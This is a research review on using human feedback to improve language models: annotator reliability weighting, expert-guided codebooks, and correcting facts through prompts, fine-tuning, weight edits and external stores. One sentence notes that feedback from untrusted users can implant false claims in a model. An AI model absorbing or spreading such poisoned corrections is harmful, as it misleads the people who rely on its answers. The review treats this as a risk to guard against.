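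A reviewer who doesn't know a fact needs evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI-written text. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. This approach still needs a random audit to catch the AI's confident errors.

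### Estimating which annotators to trust

Annotators will still disagree on some items. A majority vote counts every annotator equally, and training then usually treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) changes both practices, using a statistical approach from 1979.

Their program uses its current estimates of the annotators' error rates to calculate the probable true preference for each comparison, which may be a tie. It then uses those preferences to re-estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the truth is A, B or a tie. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

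A simplified case without ties shows why this can overturn a majority. Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks reply A and the others pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4.

A therefore has a probability of 0.8, although it lost the vote two to one.

The program then weights each comparison in DPO training by how strongly reliable annotators agree. With H as the uncertainty of the reliability-weighted vote in bits, and the scaling constant set to 1, the weight is

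½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1).

For five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so the contested comparison keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one. Using 1 − H directly as the weight would leave the 3–2 vote with only 0.03, and in tests that version did no better than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a training signal that was too weak overall.

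The full method was tested on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons), which both have several human judgements per comparison. It was added to DPO and two related training procedures on two small models, and each combination was scored with three win rates from automatic judges. The method improved 32 of the 36 win rates, 15 of them significantly. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%.

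Most of that gain came from re-estimating the true preferences. Re-estimation without the weighting gave a win rate of 45.4%, while the weighting with ordinary majority labels gave 42.5%, which was lower than plain DPO.

The program classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% with a uniform vote, and training leaves ties out. Dropping them is reasonable if the replies are equally good. But if the annotators disagreed because only one of them knew the answer, a team that paid for labels on difficult items may lose the correction it wanted. When a targeted item ends in a tie, it might be better to consult a specialist than to discard the item.

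Targeting can also distort the reliability scores. Huang and colleagues argue that annotators with many ambiguous comparisons won't be scored unfairly, because the program estimates reliability and true preferences together. That seems doubtful, as the method has no separate term for an item's difficulty. An expert who receives only the hardest items could therefore look less reliable than a colleague who receives easy ones. Giving every annotator some of the same ordinary items would make the comparison fairer.

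### Choosing the annotator together with the item

Reliability often depends on the subject. Suppose Anna has a reliability β of 2 on medicine and 0.5 on law, while Ben has 1 on both. The information in a label on a close comparison is proportional to β², so Anna's label is worth four of Ben's on a medical question but only a quarter of one on a legal question. A program that stored only their averages, 1.25 and 1, would send both questions to Anna.

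To avoid this, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each annotator a separate β for each type of question, then uses D-optimal design to choose the question and the annotator together.

A simpler procedure is to choose the item first and then find the best available annotator for it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) contrasts this with joint selection, which may multiply an item's value by the annotator's performance. Suppose one item has a value of 10 and its best annotator is right 55% of the time, while another has a value of 8 and its best annotator is right 90% of the time. The simpler procedure picks the item with a value of 10, but multiplying picks the other, because 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 is higher than 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. If the annotator is choosing between two replies, even 5.5 overstates the value of asking, because being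 right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss.

These methods need enough labels to estimate each person's skill. Scoring 227 annotators separately on ten subjects would mean 2,270 estimates. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few items, and dividing the data by subject would leave even fewer labels behind each score. For factual questions, a team might do better to start with what it already knows about its annotators, such as who has medical training.

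Selecting annotators who tend to agree is also risky when people have good reasons to differ. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that the choice of annotator then affects what the label means, and that a selection rule must cover the choice between a person and a language model as well as between individual people. If a team asks only annotators who usually side with the majority, its reward model will learn the majority's taste, which is harmful for judgements about whether a remark is offensive, though not for facts such as a date of birth.

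*LLM Hypnosis* (ICLR 2026) found that feedback from untrusted users can implant false claims in a model. Controlling who can correct the model therefore probably matters most where its knowledge is fragile.

### Asking experts where models disagree

An expert's judgement can help with more cases if it becomes a rule that a model can apply. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to label each thing a tutor said with one of 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint or praising effort, or with "none". Two experts with doctorates in the field had written a codebook, which defines the labels and explains when to use them. They then spent six months labelling, discussing and revising.

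The task was hard even for the experts, who initially disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances (41%) while writing the first version. When two copies of GPT-4o debated these cases, each taking one expert's side, the models reached the experts' eventual agreement only about half the time.

He and colleagues went back to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the six labels, scaled so that 0 means all the models agree and 1 means they choose six different labels. A three-to-three split scores 0.39. The experts then gave feedback on selected labels in three ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revised codebooks.

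To compare the codebooks, the six models used each one to label 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled. The ranges in the table cover different ways of using the same feedback.

| Expert input after the first codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.4% |
| None, but a model revises the codebook | 0 | 53.1% |
| Editing the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
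| Answering questions about the rules | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelling disputed cases and giving reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Six months of ordinary revision | About 300, for the whole project | 57.8% |

Just 120 labels with reasons, 60 from each expert, raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the first codebook and by 7.1 points over the experts' own final version. The improvement was largest for the ten labels on which the models disagreed most. On those, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

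Asking experts directly for rules worked less well than asking them to judge cases and having a model derive the rules. The experts also rated answering the questions the most demanding task, at 7 out of 7 for mental effort, compared with 3.5 for labelling cases. However, they found the questions better at raising distinctions they had not considered.

Editing may have failed partly because the experts started from the model's draft, which already contained a guess about how to settle each dispute. By contrast, when they labelled cases, they couldn't see the models' answers. Over-reliance of the kind Jain and colleagues observed could explain some of the difference, but editing also took only a third of the time.

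The comparison with six months of work needs care because the experts gave this feedback after finishing the project, so their 2.8 hours drew on everything they had learned. They always edited first, then answered questions, then labelled cases, and the labels under review differed between some of the tasks. The experts also wrote the final codebook themselves, and the models might have followed it better if GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten it.

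The study also does not show how much the targeting contributed. It did not include a comparison where the experts explained 120 randomly chosen cases, or one where they labelled the disputed cases without giving reasons, so the gain could come mainly from the reasons. The gain may not carry over to other tasks, since the study involved only two experts and one project.

### What each form of feedback conveys

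| Form | What it conveys | What it leaves out | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | Which reply is better | Why, and whether either is correct | Tone, helpfulness and other matters of preference |
| Verdict | Whether this answer is correct | The right answer, if this one is wrong | Answers that are usually right and easy to check |
| Corrected answer | The right answer to one question | Which other answers should change | Factual errors, especially on common questions |
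| General rule | How to decide a class of cases | Exceptions that nobody foresaw | Policies and categories with many similar cases |

Choosing the better of two answers is often the quickest feedback to give, but on factual questions it can reward a wrong answer when both are wrong. A verdict on whether an answer is correct avoids this, and no further feedback is needed when the answer is correct. Suppose a verdict takes one minute, finding and writing the right answer takes five, and the model is right on 80 of 100 questions. Asking for the right answer every time takes 500 minutes. Asking for a verdict every time and a correction only when the model is wrong takes 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 minutes.

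Showing the reviewer the model's answer is cheaper, but it may make a plausible mistake easier to accept. When we suspect the model is confidently wrong, it is probably worth paying for an answer from someone who hasn't seen the model's answer. Agreement between reviewers, including the agreement Google required of its experts, is also more meaningful when their answers are independent.

Asking people to explain their labels also adds time. In the study by Li and colleagues, a survey that did this took about 16 minutes, while the other surveys took 7 or 8. Collecting reasons is a poor use of time if training keeps only the labels, but it can be a good one if someone turns the reasons into rules.

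The value of writing a rule depends on how many cases it will cover. If He and colleagues had used the experts' 120 labels only to correct those 120 utterances, they could have fixed at most 120 mistakes. The revised codebook produced 11.5 more correct labels per hundred utterances, so its gain would pass 120 after about 1,040 utterances. A mistaken rule would affect just as many cases, which is a reason to test a rule on separate cases before applying it to thousands. No rule can be written for an isolated fact such as Kalai's birthday, so the most a reviewer can usefully provide is a corrected answer.

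## Writing a factual correction into the model

A corrected answer has no effect until it reaches the model. Developers can put it in the prompt, fine-tune the model on it, edit the weights directly, or keep it in an external store that the system checks before answering.

| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model reads | One conversation | The model ignores the correction |
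| Fine-tuning | Many weights | Until later training disturbs it | The model loses other facts |
| Knowledge edit | A few weight matrices | Until later training or edits disturb it | Damage builds up over many edits |
| External store | A database beside the model | Until someone removes the entry | The system misses the entry or applies it to the wrong question |

No experiment appears to have measured how fragile a model's answers are and then compared how well corrections work on the fragile and stable ones. Some studies have sorted facts by related properties, such as how consistently the model knew them or how obscure they were. Their results suggest that partly known facts are good material for fine-tuning, while obscure facts are slightly harder to edit. Confident errors are hard to correct with several methods.

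### Supplying the correction in the prompt

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this route under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. One model attempted a problem in mathematics, science or general knowledge, a second model with access to a nearly complete correct answer wrote feedback, and the first model tried again. Even Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, a leading model in early 2025, failed to make full use of the feedback. Increasing the randomness of later attempts and ruling out earlier wrong answers both helped, but the models still fell short of the target.

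The conference abstract of *Feedback Friction* reports that high confidence, measured by semantic entropy, predicted resistance to feedback. If so, prompting works worst on confident errors, where correction matters most. But a preprint of the paper lists model confidence among the causes the researchers ruled out. Confidence could predict resistance without causing it, but the two versions are hard to reconcile without more detail.

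Feedback still fixes many errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it, so feedback eliminated about 61% of the model's failures.

A fragile answer may be easier to correct in the prompt, because the model tends to follow what the surrounding text suggests. For the same reason, the model may drop the correction when the next speaker disagrees.

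### Fine-tuning on what the model half knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts into four grades by asking a model each question several times, each time after a different set of example questions and answers. A fact is highly known if the model always gives the right answer and unknown if it never does. "Maybe known" and "weakly known" facts fall in between, with the latter closer to unknown. These two middle grades are a rough measure of fragile knowledge, since the model can produce the answer but not reliably.

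After fine-tuning, accuracy stayed above 95% on highly known facts. It was lower on weakly known facts than on maybe known ones, and lowest on unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also found that maybe known facts were particularly important as training examples. This is probably because highly known facts leave little to learn and unknown facts require the model to form a new association, while training on a maybe known fact can strengthen an existing one. This supports including fragile facts in a training set, but it doesn't show how robust each correction is.

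The grading needs enough different prompts. When it used fewer than ten, the model later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked worse, because after fine-tuning the model correctly answered many more of the questions this method had flagged as unknown.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also make a model give more false answers to other questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats this as forgetting. It holds out a set of facts the model already knows well and tests the model on them after training. It also measures accuracy on the known and unknown facts used in training, to separate learning the task's format from learning new facts.

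The held-out set matters because the losses can easily exceed the gains. If 500 corrections succeed but the model gets 2% of 50,000 previously reliable answers wrong, it ends up with 500 fewer correct answers overall. This risk is especially relevant to confident errors. If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, this grading counts the correct answer, Canberra, as unknown. The corrections that add the most new information may therefore also endanger the most existing knowledge.

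### Training a correction to hold in other contexts

A fine-tuned model may give the new answer to the plain question and lose it as soon as other text appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this with structure-aware training. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B initially got wrong and trained it in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model on many rewordings of each question and answer.
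2. They made two copies of the result, a teacher whose weights stayed fixed and a student that continued to learn.
3. A program generated text to put before each question. Some of it was about related facts and some was general background or noise.
4. The teacher answered the plain question, the student answered it after the added text, and training brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

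The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_teacher(y) · ln[P_teacher(y) / P_student(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Suppose that the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. If the added text leaves the student at 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.23. If the text has no effect on the student, D is zero. Training therefore penalises the student for letting the added text change its answer.

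Xu and colleagues compared the method with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, one on reworded questions and answers and the other on questions built from supporting evidence.

| Accuracy on the 100 facts | Before training | Reworded answers | Supporting evidence | Structure-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 4.8% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Pressure from other speakers | 8.2% | 20.1% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
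| Misleading sources | 4.6% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| Average under pressure | 6.4% | 30.9% | 33.4% | 60.6% |

After training on reworded answers, the model seemed to have learned the facts, but it gave fewer than a third of the correct answers under pressure. Xu and colleagues say their method reduces brittleness by about 30%. This seems to mean percentage points, since accuracy under pressure was 27 to 30 points higher than with the other methods. Accuracy fell by 32.4 points under pressure with their method, compared with 52.0 or 61.5 points with the others, a relative reduction of 38% to 47%.

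The comparison covers one model and a small set of facts. Structure-aware training also started from the version already trained on reworded answers, so it had an extra round of training, and a fairer test would give the other methods an equally long one. But the student was trained on related or background text and tested on misleading text, which suggests it learned more than how to handle one kind of prompt.

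The new facts still seem more fragile than those the model had already learned. Pressure from other speakers removed 37.5% of the model's accuracy on the new facts, compared with 25.7% on previously learned facts with low Neighbor-Consistency Belief. The two groups contain different facts, so the comparison is only approximate. If the correction is wrong, the student's wrong answer will be just as resistant to pressure.

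### Editing a layer as a table of keys and values

A knowledge edit calculates the required weight change directly instead of training the model over many steps. As in ROME, the weight matrix W acts as a table that turns a key k, such as "the capital of Australia", into a value v = Wk. All the key-value pairs share the same weights, so changing one value can change others.

Let K₁ contain the keys to be corrected and V₁ their new values, with one column per fact. Let K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and values to be preserved. A standard edit looks for the change Δ that minimises

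‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the old ones. Since WK₀ = V₀ before the edit, the solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The first bracket is the difference between the desired values and those the layer currently returns. The inverse at the end keeps the change small in directions the old keys use heavily. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so editors usually estimate K₀ from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

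For example, suppose each key has two numbers, each value has one, and W = (1, 0). An old key (1, 0) returns 1. A new key (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6, but the edit should make it return 1.4. The smallest change to W that does this is (0.48, 0.64), which also raises the old value to 1.48. The change (0, 1) also gives the new key 1.4 but leaves the old value at 1, because the old key's second number is 0.

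The least-squares formula finds the harmless change in this example. In a real layer, the old keys use nearly every direction to some extent, so the formula has to trade errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the edit to directions that the old keys hardly use. These directions make up the null space of K₀. A projection matrix P removes every other part of the change, so that

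ΔP K₀ = 0, and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

In the small example, P would remove the first number from any change and leave only the second. The more a new key resembles the protected ones, the larger the change it needs. If the new key were (0.96, 0.28), raising its value by 0.8 would require changing the second weight by about 2.9 instead of 1.

AlphaEdit also limits the size of each change and protects earlier edits. With R for the difference V₁ − WK₁, Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits and I for the identity matrix, the final change is

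ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The protection is only approximate. Few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues allow changes in directions that are used very little, defined as those where K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01. The protection also covers only what the sampled facts represent. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that rare facts depend on directions that little else uses, and AlphaEdit may write its corrections in those same directions. If so, correcting one obscure fact could damage another that the sample didn't include.

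After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on the CounterFact test set, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited questions and 94.2% on rewordings. MEMIT, an earlier method that spreads each edit over several layers, scored 65.7% and 64.7%. But the score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after AlphaEdit, so AlphaEdit's projection did not prevent side effects.

### Damage from long series of edits

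Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, found that AlphaEdit eventually breaks down when edits arrive one at a time. They compared it with NMKE, their own version, which changes only the neurons most relevant to each fact. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the question set ZsRE, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Edits so far | AlphaEdit, edited answers | AlphaEdit, other facts | NMKE, edited answers | NMKE, other facts |
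|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1,500 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The model's knowledge of other facts deteriorated well before the edits began to fail. After 1,000 edits, 93% of the corrections worked, but the score for other facts had fallen to 0.58, so a team that checked only its corrections would have missed the damage. After 1,500 edits, the AlphaEdit model scored zero on tests of mathematics and programming.

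Fang and colleagues reported 94.5% success on ZsRE after 2,000 edits to a similar model. Editing one fact at a time may explain part of the difference, because AlphaEdit can also insert many facts in a single step, with fewer separate changes. Liu and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. AlphaEdit did better on edited answers after ten edits, and NMKE's advantage appeared only in longer series of edits.

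In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) measured how such a series changes the weights. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, the norm of the edited weight matrix, a measure of its overall size, rose from 117 to 122 after 100 edits, then to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. Li and Chu found that discarding 80% of each change reduced interference between edits without making them less successful. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that editing fewer neurons does less damage.

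A few hundred expert corrections may never make a model collapse, but edits add up over its lifetime. A team could keep a list of all its corrections and periodically apply them together to an unedited copy of the model, instead of adding each new edit to the last version.

### Which facts resist an edit

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, sorted facts in three ways before editing them. They separated known from unknown facts by whether the model could produce the target answer, and famous from obscure ones by Wikipedia page views. They also grouped questions by type, such as "which" and "why". The table shows AlphaEdit's success rates.

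| Facts compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Known / unknown | 84% / 88% | 82% / 87% |
| Obscure / famous | 82% / 88% | 76% / 82% |
| "Which" / "why" questions | 70% / 79% | 83% / 94% |

Xu and colleagues found that obscure facts also tended to have low Neighbor-Consistency Belief, so fragile facts may be slightly harder to edit. But most of the gaps are only four to six points, and Pan and colleagues give no error margins. The three comparisons also can't all describe the same set of edits, because for Llama-3.1-8B no type of question had a success rate above 79%, while known and unknown facts were both above 80%.

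The known and unknown groups are also hard to interpret. If a model can already produce the target answer, it's unclear what resistance the edit has to overcome. Pan and colleagues describe unknown facts as gaps to fill, but a model that can't produce the target answer may instead have a confident wrong one, so the comparison doesn't show whether confident errors are easier to correct.

Applying each edit five times raised success by 2 to 10 points on the difficult groups and by at most one point on the easy ones. Pan and colleagues propose repeating only the difficult edits, which cuts the estimated computing cost for 2,000 facts from $50 to $34. This saves less than a cent per fact, while a human preference label for *Skywork-Reward-V2* cost at least ten cents. Sorting facts by difficulty to save computation makes little sense when a person has already spent time on a correction, though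 whether repetition affects the model's other knowledge needs checking.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested how a fact's position in a hierarchy affects attempts to update it. They had GPT-4o arrange knowledge about economics, physics, history and biology into broad concepts, intermediate topics and specific cases. They then updated 13 models, mainly with AlphaEdit and a method for making models forget. Edits to specific cases could reach nearly perfect accuracy with few examples. Edits to broad concepts levelled off at lower accuracy because they had to affect everything below those concepts. History was harder to update than the other subjects.

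Both studies suggest that success depends on the fact as well as the editing method, and that well-established knowledge resists change, like the highly known facts that survived fine-tuning in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. But a broad concept is often more famous than a specific case, and Pan and colleagues found famous subjects easier to edit. The difference may come from how the studies define success. Pan and colleagues tested the edited question and a rewording of it, while Luo and colleagues also tested whether the change carried over to related facts.

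The same difference affects their findings on harm. With AlphaEdit, Pan and colleagues found the same general reasoning scores whatever kind of fact they edited. With MEMIT on the larger model, the score was 0.36 after editing obscure facts and 0.41 after editing famous ones, which weakly suggests that editing fragile facts may do more damage. Luo and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often changed related facts that should have stayed the same. An edit can therefore damage related knowledge without changing reasoning scores.

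*KnowledgeSmith* is inconsistent about where this spreading is worst, since its introduction points to the higher levels and its results section to the lower ones. Its comparison with fine-tuning is also weak. With ten examples, editing raised accuracy to 25%, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning, but the questions had four options, so random guessing would also average 25%.

### Ripple effects and reach

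A correction is incomplete if the model changes one answer but not the others that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test set for these dependent answers in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that leading editing methods often failed to update them. A model might say that Canberra is the capital of Australia but still answer Sydney when asked which city the capital's residents live in. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between direct questions, such as which city is a country's capital, and reversed ones, such as which country has a given city as its capital.

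Unwanted changes are harder to predict. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that they arise mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations, which may not match the connections that people see. If so, an expert's list of neighbour facts could miss many of these changes.

Reach must therefore include harm as well as benefit. As an illustration, suppose that the model currently gets all the direct and implied questions wrong. Then

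net gain = a·s + b·t − c·h,

where a is the number of future direct questions and s the share that the correction fixes, b is the number of implied questions and t the share it fixes, and c is the number of other questions that the model now gets right and h the share it breaks. Let a be 100 and s 0.95, b be 60 and t 0.4, and c be 5,000. If the correction breaks 1% of the other answers, the net gain is 95 + 24 − 50 = 69. If it breaks 3%, the result is a net loss of 31.

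An edit is harder to justify when the model's answer is fragile but usually right than when it is confidently wrong. If the model already answers 80 of the 100 direct questions correctly, a perfect edit can fix only 20, but it may break as many other answers as an edit that corrects a confident error. It may therefore do more harm than good. For fragile answers that are usually right, training that includes the contexts where the model fails may be a better choice, provided it does less damage elsewhere.

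Luo and colleagues' results add another difficulty, because the broad concepts with the most consequences are also the hardest to update fully.

### Keeping corrections outside the weights

Storing corrections outside the model leaves its weights unchanged, which avoids the damage caused by editing them. In one such method, SERAC, a classifier predicts whether a stored correction applies to a question. If one does, a smaller model generates the answer. SERAC can still fail if the classifier is wrong. Methods that add new components to a model can also degrade as corrections accumulate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the success rate of WISE, one of these methods, fell from 0.83 after ten edits to 0.37 after 2,000.

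In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built a store that could also spread corrections through logical rules. It recorded a model's true-or-false answers about 85 animals and plants, with a confidence for each answer. A program then checked the answers against 2,612 rules, such as that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Each broken rule added a penalty, as did each changed answer, and the penalty for changing an answer was higher if the model was more confident in it. The program searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

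For example, the model classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the program rejected "vertebrate". By the end of the test, the rules had raised the F1 score from 69.3% to 85.8% without changing the model. The rules could also spread mistakes. The model's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but the program reversed it because rats have tails and catch mice.

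In a brief further test, a person corrected every wrong answer in the store, six on average, after the first 10% of the questions, and the system then continued as before. Not counting the gain from the corrected answers themselves, this raised the final F1 score and consistency (the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied) by two percentage points each. A correction can therefore improve answers that nobody reviewed, if the system has rules connecting them to the corrected answer.

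The average of six corrections is probably per animal or plant, which would mean several hundred overall. Six is unlikely to be the total, because the first batch contained more than a thousand answers and an F1 score of about 72% implies far more than six errors. The person corrected every error in the batch, so the test provides no evidence about choosing which ones to correct. Kassner and colleagues call the result preliminary.

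### Tests that a correction should pass

A team needs to test a correction on more than the question that prompted it. For a model that used to name Sydney as Australia's capital, the tests might look like this.

| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal government?" | Canberra |
| Neighbour fact that should change | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | No |
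| Neighbour fact that should stay the same | "Which city has the Sydney Opera House?" | Sydney |
| Misleading context | The original question, after several speakers answer "Sydney" | Canberra |
| Unrelated fact | "What is Greenland's national animal?" | Polar bear, if the model knew this before |

The rewordings and misleading passages used for testing must differ from those used in training, because the model may have learned to handle only those examples. Neighbour questions should include reversed questions and ones that combine two facts, since a model can answer a direct question correctly without having updated related facts. The model should also still distinguish the past from the present. Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927, so a model that answers "Canberra" when asked where it met in 1920 has applied the correction too widely.

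To check whether the correction affected unrelated facts, the team should ask the model the same questions about them before and after the correction, and subtract the changes that occur by chance. The sample must be large, because a model that still answers all 300 previously correct questions correctly could have lost about 1% of the unrelated facts it knew.

These tests take little of the expert's time, because a program can ask the questions and compare most of the answers. They need to cover earlier corrections as well as the latest ones, because new edits can undo old ones.
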